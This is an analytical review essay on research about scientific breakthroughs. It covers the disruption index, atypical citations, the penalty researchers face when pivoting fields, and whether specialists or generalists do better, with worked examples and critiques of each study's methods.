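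Recombination theory treats ideas as complements, which are worth more together than apart. Li and colleagues argue that breakthroughs are more often substitutes, which replace existing ideas. Combining distant ideas makes replacement less likely, because the result rarely serves the same purpose as any of its parts. Their example is a television that also heats food, which would be novel but wouldn't replace televisions or microwave ovens. By contrast, the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, served the same purpose as an earlier design called LSTM and replaced it because it runs more efficiently on modern hardware.

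On this view, someone who searches within a single field may still produce radical work, because people who know a field well are best placed to notice what its dominant idea can't explain. If Li and colleagues are right, the case for specialists is stronger than recombination theory implies.

### Turing and other named breakthroughs

Their main example is Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They score atypicality by reversing the sign of the z score that defines tail novelty, so higher scores mean more unusual sources and scores above zero mean high tail novelty. Turing's paper scores −13.75 on atypicality, which makes it conventional, but 0.71 on disruption.

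This example is weaker than it looks because three of Turing's seven references are textbooks, which the atypicality method leaves out. The score therefore rests on at most four articles and six pairs. A score of −13.75 is also not especially conventional. Highly cited theory papers in the same data average −39.9, so Turing's sources were more unusual than theirs.

It is also unclear what Turing displaced. His paper has 2,700 citations in the data, compared with 229 for its most-cited source, Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of formal proof. But Turing's paper did not replace Gödel's theorems, which are still true and which logicians still teach.

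Turing's paper is one of the ten that scientists named most often as disruptive in the survey for the 2019 study of team size. All ten have positive disruption scores, with an average of 0.58. This is partly a result of the survey's design, since a measure of disruption ought to do well on papers that people nominated for being disruptive. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports that the survey defined "disruptive" papers as "punctuated advances beyond previous theory, methods, or findings", and "developmental" papers as ones that extend or improve earlier work. The interviewers also gave two examples, the self-organised criticality paper, which scores very high on the index, and the Bose–Einstein experiment, which scores very low. Scientists asked for the most important discoveries might have named other papers.

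The landmark papers that *Nature* chose for its anniversary are a fairer test than the survey, because the editors weren't asked about disruption. Li and colleagues found nine of the ten in their data, and all nine have disruption scores above zero, compared with only about half of highly cited papers. Their text gives an average score of 0.15, but the scores in their table average 0.49. Nine papers is a small sample, but the link between disruption and recognised breakthroughs doesn't come entirely from the survey's wording.

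The two lists contain 17 different papers with an atypicality score, and eight of them score above zero. Two, Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper on "small-world" networks and a 1992 paper on porous materials, are in the top 1% of all papers for atypicality. Atypicality is a poor way to identify these breakthroughs, but unusual combinations don't seem to have prevented them.

A larger test was less favourable to the disruption index. In *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (2026) used a survey in which scientists in Norway assessed 1,214 of their own papers from 2015 to 2018 and called 27% of them groundbreaking. These papers scored slightly lower on disruption than the same scientists' other papers, after adjustments for field, year, type of contribution and number of references. However, scientists are not impartial judges of their own work, few of these papers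 can have been breakthroughs on the scale of Turing's, and the citation window was only five years.

Leibel and colleagues also describe an analysis by Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken (2020) of 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. Only 11% challenged the existing literature, while 77% addressed a known question and agreed with existing theory. By that count, breakthroughs sometimes displace earlier ideas but usually don't.

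### The trade-off across 41 million papers

The broadest evidence comes from 41 million papers published between 1965 and 2020. Average disruption fell as atypicality rose, and the pattern held across broad areas of science, periods, team sizes and levels of citation. Li and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that obscure sources aren't inflating the disruption index. If they were, atypical papers would tend to look more disruptive, because later researchers might not trace a paper's scattered sources and might cite the paper alone.

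The result depends on how atypicality is summarised. Li and colleagues say that an earlier study, Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), did not fully separate tail novelty from median conventionality, and that the negative relationship is clear when they use tail novelty alone.

A harder problem is that both scores come from the same reference list, so citation habits could influence both. As a check, Li and colleagues also measured novelty as the greatest distance between any two fields among a paper's references. They took the distances from three language models, and with each model, papers with a wider span were less disruptive. But the greatest distance also tends to rise with the number of references, so the length of the list could still explain the result.

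Researchers' styles could also produce the pattern, if some people prefer conventional sources and ambitious targets. To account for this, Li and colleagues compared the two versions of 2,461 works, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed from it. The versions appeared 2.5 years apart on average, and in 97.7% of cases no later paper cited both. When the later version's sources were more atypical than the earlier version's, its disruption was lower.

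This comparison holds the authors and the basic idea constant, but not the number of references. One conference paper in the data had 11 references, and its journal version had 47. Added references can lower the disruption index even if nobody treats the work differently. In the earlier example, a paper scores 0.20 because 30 later papers cite it but not its sources, ten cite both it and its sources, and 60 cite only its sources.

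Suppose this is the conference version, and the journal version has the same number of citations, from papers with the same reference lists, but its authors have added sources from another field. Eight of the 30 papers happen to cite one of the added sources, so they move into the group that cites both. Another 140 papers cite only the added sources:

journal version = (22 − 18) ÷ (22 + 18 + 200) = 0.02

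The disruption score has fallen by 90%, and the sources have probably become more atypical. Li and colleagues note that authors often add diverse references during revision, but they interpret the fall in disruption as a real tension between recombining earlier ideas and displacing them. Comparing only versions with reference lists of similar length would help to show whether the fall comes from that tension or from the added references.

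The effect is also small. The fitted slope is −0.0009, so a ten-point rise in atypicality goes with a fall of about 0.009 on a scale from −1 to 1. A fall of that size could still change a paper's rank noticeably, but it is weak evidence that a wider search stops a paper from displacing earlier work.

Li, Lin and Wu have a partial reply to the problem of added references. Lin and colleagues argue that the index depends mainly on a paper's most-cited source, because a few works attract most citations. In a random sample of 1,000 papers, which had 29 references on average, a paper's most-cited source received 40% of all citations to its sources. Adding obscure references to a revised version should therefore change the index little if the most-cited source stays the same.

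However, that leaves 60% of the citations to the other sources, and a revision may add a source more famous than any in the original. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), a review by Leibel and Bornmann, warns that highly cited sources can bias the score. Leibel and colleagues describe a case study in which a single highly cited source severely reduced the score.

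### Disruptive papers and their most-cited sources

Li and colleagues treat a paper's most-cited source as the dominant idea it builds on. They used a language model to compare the titles and abstracts of 136,831 papers, each with at least 500 citations, with those of their most-cited sources. The most atypical papers were about 13 percentile points less similar to these sources than the least atypical papers were. This fits their claim that novel papers take a familiar idea in a new direction.

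The relationship between disruption and similarity is V-shaped. Papers with the most negative disruption scores closely resemble their most-cited source, papers near zero resemble it least, and similarity rises again among papers with positive scores. Among 24,777 papers with positive scores, similarity rose by 65 percentile points from the bottom to the top of the disruption scale. Adjusting for field, decade, team size and whether a paper and its source shared a subfield reduced this to 49 points. Also adjusting for differences in citations and publication year reduced it to 29.

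So the most disruptive papers tend to stay close in topic to their main source, but so do the papers that most clearly extend one. An employer can't tell from topic alone whether a paper disrupts its main source or extends it.

The low point of the V may have a simpler explanation, which is that some papers' main source is a method used throughout science. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2019 paper on migrating waterfowl whose most-cited source is a 1995 statistics paper on testing many hypotheses at once. The similarity between the two is low, at 0.24, and the waterfowl paper's disruption score is 0.000051. Researchers in every field cite the statistics paper, so no paper about birds could draw citations away from it. A paper that relies on such a tool will have a distant main source and a score near zero even if it overturns earlier ideas in its own field. The adjustment for citations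 probably removes only part of this problem.

Another of their examples shows that a paper can displace earlier work with only a modest advance. A 1972 paper on identifying the chemicals in lichens has a similarity of 0.86 to its most-cited source, a 1970 paper on the same technique. It scores 0.31 on disruption, in the top 1%. Its title includes the phrase "improved conditions and new data", which would make it a developmental paper by the survey's definition. Later researchers presumably cited it instead of the 1970 paper because it was more useful, but few people would call it a breakthrough.

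Lin and colleagues sorted papers into 292 fields and looked at 49,077 papers with more than 100 citations and a disruption score above 0.2. About 52% shared a field with their most-cited source, compared with 1.4% expected if sources were chosen at random. Researchers don't choose sources at random, so ordinary papers would have been a better comparison. Nearly half of these highly disruptive papers also did not share a field with the work they supposedly displaced.

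Disruptive papers were also more likely than atypical ones to receive few citations for years and then a surge. Li and colleagues conclude that displacement has a longer-lasting influence. Part of this pattern could result from how disruption is measured. A paper's disruption score rises when later papers cite it without citing its sources, and researchers who rediscover a paper after 30 years will often leave out its sources, which are even older.

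### New methods and new theories

The kind of contribution a paper makes matters as well as the sources it combines. *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (Leahey, Lee and Funk, 2023) compared new methods, theories and results in 2,540 papers from *Citation Classics*, a series of essays about highly cited work. Papers with new methods tended to be more disruptive and papers with new theories less disruptive, while new results made no consistent difference. Leahey and colleagues suggest that methods disrupt because they are portable and seldom change as people apply them.

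Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 48,626 highly cited papers that a language model had classified. Methods papers averaged 0.032 on disruption, compared with 0.013 for theory papers, a gap of about five percentile points after adjustment. Theory papers had more atypical sources, but only by about one percentile point, so the study supports the claim that methods are more disruptive but gives little support to the claim that theories are more novel.

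Li and colleagues also compared the 5,000 most-cited theories and methods in successive decades. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists, theories scored 0.63 in 2024 and methods 0.46. Theories last longer, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of abandoning a framework that a whole discipline relies on.

Citation habits could explain some of the difference. A biologist who uses a laboratory technique needs to cite only the version used, whereas a sociologist who applies a theory often cites the older theories it came from. Methods would then score higher on disruption even if they changed science no more than theories did.

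### New topics in nanotechnology patents

An older patent study, *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015), avoids many of these problems because it measures new ideas from text. It examined American patents on carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules). Grouping patents with identical abstracts left 2,384 inventions.

Kaplan and Vakili used topic modelling, in which an algorithm finds sets of words that tend to occur together. Three nanotechnology researchers labelled the 100 topics it produced, which included reinforced golf balls and DNA detectors. Kaplan and Vakili counted a patent as originating a topic if the topic made up at least a fifth of its abstract and the inventors applied within 12 months of the topic's first appearance. There were 189 such patents. They measured breadth by how distant and how varied the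 technical classes of the cited patents were.

Patents that originated topics drew on closer and less varied sources. Of these patents, 11% were among the most-cited 5%, compared with 4% of other patents. Broader sources were directly associated with more citations, although this relationship was clear only for distance and only for the total number of citations. But broader sources were also associated with a lower chance of originating a topic, and so with fewer citations. The overall relationship between breadth and citations was not distinguishable from zero.

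Kaplan and Vakili also found that inventors with more earlier patents were more likely to originate topics. This suggests that experience helps, but they point out that the pattern could reflect deep knowledge of a field or skill at combining ideas.

The patents all involve nanotubes, and a topic that was new there may have been old elsewhere. A broad search might matter more for founding a field than for opening a topic within it. Even so, this is the best support for Li and colleagues' general argument, because the measure of new topics doesn't depend on citations and the analysis adjusted for the number of patents cited.

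A weaker form of their argument still holds. Drawing on unusual sources is different from displacing earlier ideas. Narrow, conventional sources can lead to important new ideas, so a specialist's narrow reference list is no reason to expect incremental work. But the evidence doesn't establish that unusual combinations make displacement less likely, because longer reference lists could produce much of the negative relationship. These studies, too, did not measure how broad the authors' own knowledge was.

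### Distant combinations are becoming less common

Distant combinations may make up a shrinking share of science. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The conservative turn in science*, studied 817 million citations among 56 million articles published from 1960 to 2025. Each article belongs to one to three of 252 subfields. They counted a citation as completely external if the two articles shared no subfield.

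The share of these citations fell from 50–60% at the start of the period to 20–30% at the end. The share between articles that had some subfields in common, but also at least one each that the other lacked, rose from 20–40% to 50–60%. Nearly all pairs of subfields now have some citations between them, whereas in 1960 about half of the pairs from different broad areas of science had none. But the average strength of these links has barely changed.

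Zhang and colleagues say this qualifies the results of Li and colleagues, which left open the possibility that distant recombination was flourishing while disruption declined. In Li and colleagues' data, the share of papers with atypicality above zero rose from nearly 20% in 1965 to over 50% in 2020. Both trends can be real, because atypicality compares the journals in a reference list with one another, while Zhang and colleagues compare an article with each of its sources. Suppose an article belongs to both genetics and computer science and cites one paper from each. Its two sources may be an unusual pair, but the article shares a subfield with each of them. Some of the decline that Zhang and colleagues report could therefore reflect growth in work that sits between older fields rather than a loss of interest in distant ideas.

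Zhang and colleagues' counting method also exaggerates the share of citations between articles whose subfields partly overlap. They count a citation once for every pair of subfields involved, so a citation between two articles with three subfields each counts nine times, while one between two single-subfield articles counts once. Partly overlapping articles must have at least two subfields each, so every citation between them counts at least four times. The method would also distort the trend if recent articles tend to have more subfields.

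Zhang and colleagues connect the decline in distant citations with the reported decline in disruption. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' result, because if distant combinations are less disruptive, making fewer of them should raise average disruption. Zhang and colleagues did not track the outcomes of particular combinations. A rare combination may be a neglected opportunity, or researchers may avoid it because it seldom works, and citation shares don't show which.

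## What happens when researchers change field

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers' new papers with their recent work. The further a paper departed from that work, the less likely it was to be highly cited.

### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues measure each move by its pivot size, a score from 0 to 1. They take the journals that a new paper cites and the journals that its author's papers from the previous three years cited, and work out each journal's share of the references. They then compare the two sets of shares:

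cosine similarity = sum of (new share × past share) ÷ (√sum of squared new shares × √sum of squared past shares)

pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity

Pivot size is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no journal in common.

Suppose a paper cites journals B and C equally. One author's past references are 80% to journal A and 20% to B. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10, and the denominator is 0.71 × 0.82, or 0.58, so the similarity is 0.17 and the pivot size is 0.83. A second author's past references are spread equally over A, B, C and D. The numerator is 0.25 and the denominator is 0.35, so the similarity is 0.71 and the pivot size is 0.29.

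The second author is broader but makes the smaller pivot, because B and C are already familiar. If both authors moved to a journal neither had cited before, both would score 1. Pivot size therefore measures how far a new move takes researchers from their past work, and is not evidence against breadth they already have.

A paper can also be broad even if its pivot is small. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' scores. If a specialist who has only ever cited A and another who has only cited B write a paper that cites both equally, each author scores 0.29, and so does the paper. This is the same score as the broad author above.

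### The penalty

The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. Papers with the smallest pivots became hits (the top 5% for their field and year) 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those with the largest.

Papers with large pivots were less likely to be great successes. The tenth of papers with the smallest pivots were about three to seven times as likely as the tenth with the largest to reach thresholds between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, and large pivots did relatively worse at the higher thresholds, including the top 1%. Highly novel papers, by contrast, had both more great successes and more failures. Pivots and novelty can have different results because a paper can be new to its author without being new to anyone else, as a cardiologist's first paper on soil chemistry might be.

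Slow recognition doesn't seem to explain the penalty either, since the penalty was similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years. It also appears in outcomes other than citations by researchers. Large-pivot papers were less likely to be cited in patents, and inventors' large-pivot patents added less to the share price of the companies that owned them.

The problem may be worse than published papers suggest. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all those with the smallest pivots were later published, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest. If the same proportion applied to the main sample, counting unpublished work would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to about 1.5%. The study's supplement describes this as a fall of about two-thirds, but its figures imply a fall of one-third.

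Part of the gap arises because the researchers who make large pivots differ from those who make small ones. The table shows how much the chance of a hit falls as pivot size goes from 0 to 1. It uses 3.7 million observations from 2005 to 2010, for authors with several papers in the same journal and field.

| Papers compared | Fall in chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| All authors' papers | 7.5 percentage points |
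| The same author's papers | 4.1 points |
| The same author's papers in the same field | 4.3 points |
| The same author's papers in the same journal | 3.1 points |

Nearly half of the penalty in this sample disappears when each author's papers are compared only with that author's other papers. Authors who make large pivots must therefore differ from other authors in ways that also affect their citations. Most of the penalty remains among papers published in the same journal, so journals' reluctance to accept newcomers' work can't be the whole explanation.

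The penalty appears at every career stage, but estimates differ on when it is largest. Among all researchers who published in 2010, it grew slightly with each year since their first publication. Hill and colleagues call the increase small, but it comes to about a third over 20 years. When they compared papers by the same researcher, and included only researchers with five papers in the previous three years, the penalty was largest one to three years into a career (5.0 points) and smallest after ten or more years (3.1 points). These estimates are too imprecise to show that the penalty differs between career stages.

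Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 93.5% of 153 fields. The ten exceptions contain only 0.18% of papers, but the three largest are in computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware. The database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so computer scientists can appear to pivot when they are only citing this year's edition of the same conference. The larger computing fields follow the usual pattern.

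The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, arranged one evaluation of the study under an earlier title (Kao and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also raised the timing of rewards, changes in journal preferences and the use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots.

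The supplement to the published article addresses most of these concerns. It varies the citation window, compares papers in the same journal, and replaces the 40,225 journals with 154 fields, and the penalty remains. The concern about benefits is harder to answer with these data, because a pivot might help the researcher's new field or improve the researcher's later papers, and a score for the pivoting paper would not measure either effect.

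### Researchers whom events pushed or pulled

Even comparing papers by the same author can mislead, because people may move when their work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers who had an outside reason to move. They used retractions, which make the work they undermine less attractive to build on. They compared people who had cited, but not written, any of 13,455 retracted papers before the retraction with 162,793 similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

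Among the 18,505 researchers who had cited a retracted paper at least twice, average pivot size rose by 0.037 after the retraction, relative to the comparison group, and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Among the 164,988 who had cited one at least once, pivot size rose by 0.025 and the hit rate fell by 0.4 points. Researchers who had relied more on the retracted work made larger pivots, and their hit rate fell further.

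If the extra pivoting caused the whole fall in the hit rate, an increase of 0.1 in pivot size would lower the rate by 1.6 to 1.9 points. That is at least three times the effect found by comparing authors with themselves, which suggests that retractions also hurt these researchers in other ways. They may have lost months to a result that turned out to be wrong, or readers may have become wary of all work in that line of research, including papers by people who stayed.

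A smaller test in psychology gives more reason for doubt. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat 100 published studies, and 64 of them failed to replicate. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies then increased their pivot size by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If pivoting caused the whole fall, an increase of 0.1 in pivot size would lower the hit rate by 11 points, more than twice the average hit rate for all papers. The estimate is very imprecise, but it is hard to believe that pivoting was the only cause. These events support the claim that researchers do worse after involuntary moves, but they don't show how much of the decline comes from the move itself.

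Hill and colleagues found 95,500 papers from 2020 on COVID-19, a new subject for researchers. In their examples, some researchers moved much further from their earlier work than others. One who had studied bat viruses and a related coronavirus in camels had a pivot size of 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus. Another, who had worked on HIV and influenza, had a pivot size of 0.51 for a paper on vaccines, and a third, who had modelled urban crime, had one of 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

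These papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journals had become hits. Larger pivots again did worse, including when the COVID-19 papers were compared with the same researchers' other papers from that year. But the penalty was less consistent, appearing in 59.5% of 111 fields for COVID-19 papers and 89.5% of 149 fields for other papers from 2020. Some fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so chance probably explains some of the exceptions. Newcomers may also be at less of a disadvantage when a subject is new to everyone.

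COVID-19 papers had 28% more authors than is typical for their fields, and unusually many of them had never worked together before. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with higher impact, but neither removed the penalty for changing field.

### Why large pivots do worse

Hill and colleagues' data suggest that newcomers to a field seem to bring unusual sources but lack the familiar ones, which may explain why their papers are less often hits. Between 49% and 58% of large-pivot papers have high tail novelty, compared with 31% of papers with the smallest pivots. But only 27% to 30% of large-pivot papers have high median conventionality, compared with 79% of those with the smallest pivots. Papers with both features have the highest hit rates.

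But this explains little of the penalty. In a sample of 2010 papers with nearly identical median conventionality (the middle 2% of the range), raising pivot size from 0 to 1 still lowered the chance of a hit by 10.6 percentage points. Adjusting for tail novelty and the remaining differences in conventionality reduced this only to 10.1 points. A newcomer would probably gain very little by adding some standard references to their paper.

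Another possibility is that people who move leave behind their specialised knowledge, reputation and contacts. If that were the whole explanation, people who moved before acquiring these should be no worse off. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. About 38.5% of the applicants wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. The researchers used the text of published abstracts to measure how far apart the two subjects were, and compared people who applied to the same programme in the same year.

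After allowing for grades, test scores and other characteristics, Xiang and colleagues found that an applicant making an average-sized move was 0.8 percentage points less likely to get in, against an overall admission rate of 15%. This is equivalent to having undergraduate grades 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Among those who enrolled, students who had made an average-sized move were also 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time. Some of the disadvantage of changing field must therefore come from something other than abandoning an established career, such as gaps in basic training.

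But the movers who enrolled published about as much as other students and received about as many citations. They were no more likely than other students to be among the most-cited fifth of their year. An admissions committee had already selected these movers, so they may have been stronger than the average person who wants to change field. A reference from someone who published in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. This result was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on the two alternative measures.

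### The case for outsiders

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) seems to contradict the pivot penalty. Shi and Evans trained a model on earlier papers to predict which keywords, and which cited journals, would appear together the following year. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. In a sample of ten million biomedical papers, nearly half of those with the most surprising keywords and journals were in the top 10% by citations for their year.

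Shi and Evans then scored each paper on how unusual its authors' individual careers were, how unusual the team's mix of backgrounds was, and how far its journal was from those its authors had published in before. They call a long move between journals an expedition. Papers from the most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, so about 35% of them were hits. Unusual careers and unusual teams were also associated with more hits, but less strongly. The link between expeditions and hits was even stronger in physics but absent in patents.

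The results may differ because an expedition and a pivot are different moves. A statistician who publishes a method in a medical journal but cites mostly the usual statistics papers is on an expedition, because the audience is new, but has made only a small pivot, because the sources are familiar. The two studies could both be right if outsiders succeed when they take what they know to people who lack it, and struggle when they have to rely on literature they have only just read.

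The 3.5-fold advantage is probably too high, though. Shi and Evans compared each paper with all others from its year, not with others from its field, so an author who moved into a heavily cited area would look more successful for that reason alone. The way they measure distance may matter more:

expedition score = average of (1 − similarity between an earlier journal and the publishing journal)

The similarity depends on how each journal's content is spread over fields. If a general journal covers ten fields equally, its similarity to a journal devoted to one of them is 0.1, so a specialist who publishes in the general journal scores 0.9 without leaving their own subject. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* attract many citations, so some of the apparent success of expeditions may be due to publication in prominent general journals. The same problem could affect the physics results, because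 *Physical Review Letters*, a prominent journal that covers all of physics, is one of only 12 journals in that sample.

The career score has a similar weakness. It multiplies a probability for every journal a scientist has published in, so each additional journal can only make the career look more unusual. A prolific specialist may therefore seem to have a more unusual career than a generalist with a handful of papers. The modest success of unusual careers in this study is therefore poor evidence either for or against hiring generalists.

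Outsiders may also do worse than they could because established researchers keep them out. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists after they died at the height of their careers. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the field, so the death is the likely cause of a change soon afterwards.

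Azoulay and colleagues found that after a leading scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8% on average. These new papers drew on different literature and were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many of their authors had not been active in the field before. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the scientist while he or she was alive. Even after the death, they entered only fields where the remaining researchers were not too hostile to ideas from outside.

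This is better evidence of cause and effect than most studies of outsiders, but it addresses a different question from Hill and colleagues' study. It shows that a field can gain when newcomers arrive, but not that the newcomers did better than they would have by staying in their old fields, or what happened to people who tried to enter and failed to publish.

Yang's *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science* (2025), which covers 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from 1950 to 2020, also supports moving. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on disruption, Yang found that an increase of one standard deviation in topic switching made papers 39% more likely to be disruptive. Scientists also switched less over time, as disruption declined. The revised version of *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*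 (2023) reports that, in Yang's study, switching also went with more novelty and interdisciplinarity but might involve a trade-off with traditional measures such as citations.

That trade-off would make Yang's result compatible with the pivot penalty, since a paper can displace earlier work without becoming a hit. But the disruption index may overstate how much newcomers' papers displace earlier work. If an ecologist moves into economics and writes a paper that cites mainly ecology, economists who build on it will seldom cite its ecological sources. The paper will then look disruptive even if it has displaced nothing in economics. Li and colleagues' evidence against such inflation concerned atypical papers in general, not papers whose authors had changed topic.

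### Whether the penalty fades

Measured pivot size falls quickly as a researcher publishes in a new field. Suppose a researcher's last four papers cite only journal A, and the researcher then moves to a field where every paper cites only journal B, with the same number of references each time. As long as the old papers remain within the three-year window, the first five papers in the new field have pivot sizes of 1, 0.76, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.29. If the penalty depends on pivot size, most of it should be gone by the fifth paper.

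That follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence that movers recover. Hill and colleagues compared papers at different distances from an author's earlier work, rather than a mover's first years in a field with later ones. The penalty remained when they measured distance from an author's whole career instead of the last three years. On that measure, an experienced researcher's pivot size would take longer to fall.

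Studies of careers give mixed results. *Become a better you* (2021) used the publication records of more than 14,000 physicists. The more they changed direction, the more likely they were to improve on the impact of their past work, and those who stayed with familiar topics did not publish faster than those who established themselves in a new field. *The impact of switching research fields* (Berkowitz, 2021) gives the example of Karissa Sanbonmatsu, who joined Los Alamos National Laboratory as a plasma physicist and moved into biophysics after becoming a principal investigator.

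This is a correlation, and it may overstate what a typical mover can expect. Physicists whose early work attracted little attention had the most reason to move and the most room to improve. Those who moved and then left research would not have a long enough record to be included in the comparison. The evidence on doctoral students who had changed subject is more encouraging, because their early publication and citation counts were similar to those of their classmates, although they took longer to graduate.

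The timing and distance of moves may matter too. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that scientists who switched topics often, whether in the first 12 years of their careers or later, had fewer citations per paper. The early switchers also published less, while the later ones published more. *Switch more with shorter moves* separated the frequency of switches from their distance, and found that scientists who moved often but to nearby topics had notably better results later. That fits the pivot penalty, since many short moves can eventually take someone a long way without any one paper being far from the work before it.

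Time spent on an earlier topic can also remain useful after a move. Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about their doctoral and postdoctoral training and traced their publications for 15 years after the doctorate. Scientists who had spent longer on their first topic later produced more novel work, but beyond a certain point more time went with less novelty. These effects lasted for over ten years after the scientists switched topics. Mattsson and Shibayama suggest that working on a topic by trial and error teaches creative skills that carry over to other subjects. Everyone in the survey had stayed in research until mid-career, so we can't tell from it whether the same training helped people who changed topic and then left research.

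## Specialists and generalists compared directly

The pivot penalty concerns researchers who move into a new field, so it is weak evidence about people who already have experience in several. Comparing specialists with generalists requires measuring the breadth of each person's past work and then tracking what they produce. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) did this for theoretical mathematicians and found that whether specialists or generalists did better depended on how fast a subfield was changing.

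Their reasoning is based on how researchers combine ideas. When few new ideas are arriving in a field, specialists gradually use up the promising combinations of familiar ones, and habit may stop them from seeing others. In a 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, people solved five water-jug puzzles with the same method. They then received puzzles that this method would solve laboriously but that also had a much simpler solution. None of them found the simpler solution, compared with more than 60% of a group whom Luchins had warned to be careful. Generalists in a slow field can borrow ideas from elsewhere, and they have time to keep up with specialists. When a field speeds up, the new ideas come from inside it. Specialists can absorb these sooner and judge better which are useful, while generalists have several fields to follow at once.

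To test this, Teodoridis and colleagues used a change that came from outside the fields, the collapse of the Soviet Union. Comparing fast fields with slow ones wouldn't have worked, because good researchers make their own fields move faster.

### Soviet mathematics reaches the rest of the world

The Soviet Union had some of the world's best mathematicians, but its government stopped them from publishing abroad or corresponding with foreign colleagues, and rarely let them travel outside Eastern Europe. After the collapse, which the study dates to 1989, foreigners suddenly had access to decades of work that had been largely out of reach. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that he had asked a Soviet mathematician for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

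The new knowledge affected some subfields much more than others. Soviet mathematicians had contributed most to integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations, and least to commutative rings.

Teodoridis and colleagues used the American Mathematical Society's database, which assigns each paper in theoretical mathematics to one of 33 subfields. They collected papers from 1980 to 2000, leaving out Soviet authors and any paper with a Soviet co-author. They kept mathematicians with at least four papers from 1980 to 1989, and scored the breadth of each one's work in those years:

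diversification = 1 − √(sum of squared shares of the person's papers in each subfield)

Specialists are people who published in only one subfield, which gives a score of 0. Generalists are the top 10%, who scored above 0.29, about what someone would get by dividing their papers evenly between two subfields. The highest score in the sample was 0.53, equivalent to an even division among four or five subfields. These generalists were broad for mathematicians, but an employer might well call most of them specialists.

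Excluding everyone in between left 6,358 mathematicians. The generalists had published slightly more before the collapse, partly because people who write more papers have more chances to enter a second subfield. So Teodoridis and colleagues also built a sample of 2,038 specialists and 2,038 generalists, matched on papers, citations, year of first publication and trend in output.

To measure exposure to Soviet work, the study ranks subfields by Soviet contribution and gives each a weight of one divided by its rank. Integral equations, ranked first, has a weight of 1, Fourier analysis 0.5 and commutative rings 0.03. A mathematician's exposure is the average weight of his or her papers. The study treats the 10% of mathematicians with the highest exposure as working in fast-changing subfields and everyone else as working in slow-changing ones.

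### Who gained and who lost

The main outcome is each mathematician's yearly count of papers, with each paper counted as one plus the citations it had by 2014. Teodoridis and colleagues compared each mathematician's output before and after the collapse, then compared the change for specialists with the change for generalists. They also compared how much those changes differed in fast subfields and in slow ones.

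In an invented example, everyone starts with an output of 10. In fast subfields, specialists rise to 12 and generalists fall to 8, so specialists produce 1.5 times as much as generalists. In slow subfields, specialists fall to 8 and generalists stay at 10, so specialists produce 0.8 times as much. The study's main estimate is the ratio of these two figures, which in this example is 1.5 ÷ 0.8, or 1.88. Specialists in fast subfields are only 50% ahead of the generalists there, although the ratio looks like an 88% gain.

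The table gives the coefficients, all of which are significant at the 5% level. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient and subtracting 1 gives the percentage change.

| Change after the collapse | Papers | Papers weighted by citations | Weighted by citations, matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slow subfields | −0.078 | −0.254 | −0.241 |
| Extra relative change for specialists in fast subfields | 0.315 | 0.605 | 0.777 |
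| Generalists in fast subfields relative to generalists in slow ones | −0.264 | −0.454 | −0.610 |

In slow subfields, specialists' citation-weighted output fell by 22% relative to generalists'. The coefficient of 0.605 corresponds to an increase of 83%, which INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow*, a summary by one of the study's authors, describes as specialists publishing 83% more papers than generalists. That is wrong because the 83% includes specialists' losses in slow subfields and counts citations as well as papers. Adding the negative coefficient for slow subfields to 0.605 gives 0.351, which means specialists gained 42% on generalists in fast subfields. Their gain in fast subfields was 71% in the matched sample, and 27% on a simple count of papers in the full sample.

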